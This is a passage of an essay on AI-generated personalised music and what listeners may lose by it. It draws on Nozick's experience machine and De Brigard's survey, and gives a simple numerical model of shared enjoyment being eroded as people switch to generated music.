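Joan might pass all these tests and still have lost something, if music matters for more than how it makes her feel. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a machine that gives people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. Someone could float in a tank and feel exactly as if she were writing a great novel. Nozick argued that if only our experiences mattered, we would have no reason to refuse to plug in. Most of us would refuse, he thought, so we must care about other things. He suggested that we want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't create.

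In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine like Nozick's and could leave. About half chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and most chose to stay when told that they were really in prison. De Brigard suggests that people who refuse to enter Nozick's machine may prefer the life they already know. The same preference could explain why Joan would have kept jazz in January and would keep her software in December. But about half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to leave, so the results don't show that people care only about how their lives feel.

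Joan's software is also much less extreme than Nozick's machine, because she knows that a model composed the music and she really is listening to it. But she loses some contact with other people. A jazz record lets her hear what particular musicians chose to play together. She can also talk about it with anyone else who has heard it, whereas nobody else has heard her string pieces.

Monash Lens' *Entertainment v culture* describes a hypothetical service that generates a film for each viewer, with the viewer as the star if they like. It argues that people who never encounter art they dislike will lose the ability to judge art through disuse. That prediction is speculative. The article also asks what happens to a culture when everyone watches different films.

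Suppose 100 people listen to the same music, and each gets 0.05 points of enjoyment for every other person who shares it. That gives each of them 4.95 points on top of their enjoyment of the music itself. Generated music would give each person 3 extra points because it fits their taste more closely, but they would have nobody to share it with, so most people have no reason to switch. Now suppose 40 people switch anyway, perhaps because they don't care much about sharing. The remaining 60 now get only 2.95 points each from sharing, so they switch too. They end up with 3 points instead of 4.95, even though each of them made the better choice available. Asking one listener whether she was happy with her own switch wouldn't reveal this loss, because part of it falls on other people.

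People can share generated music, though the example assumes they can't. Joan could send her favorite string piece to a friend, and if enough people liked it, it could become a shared work like any other. The software would have to let her save the piece and pass it on unchanged, instead of making a new version for each listener.
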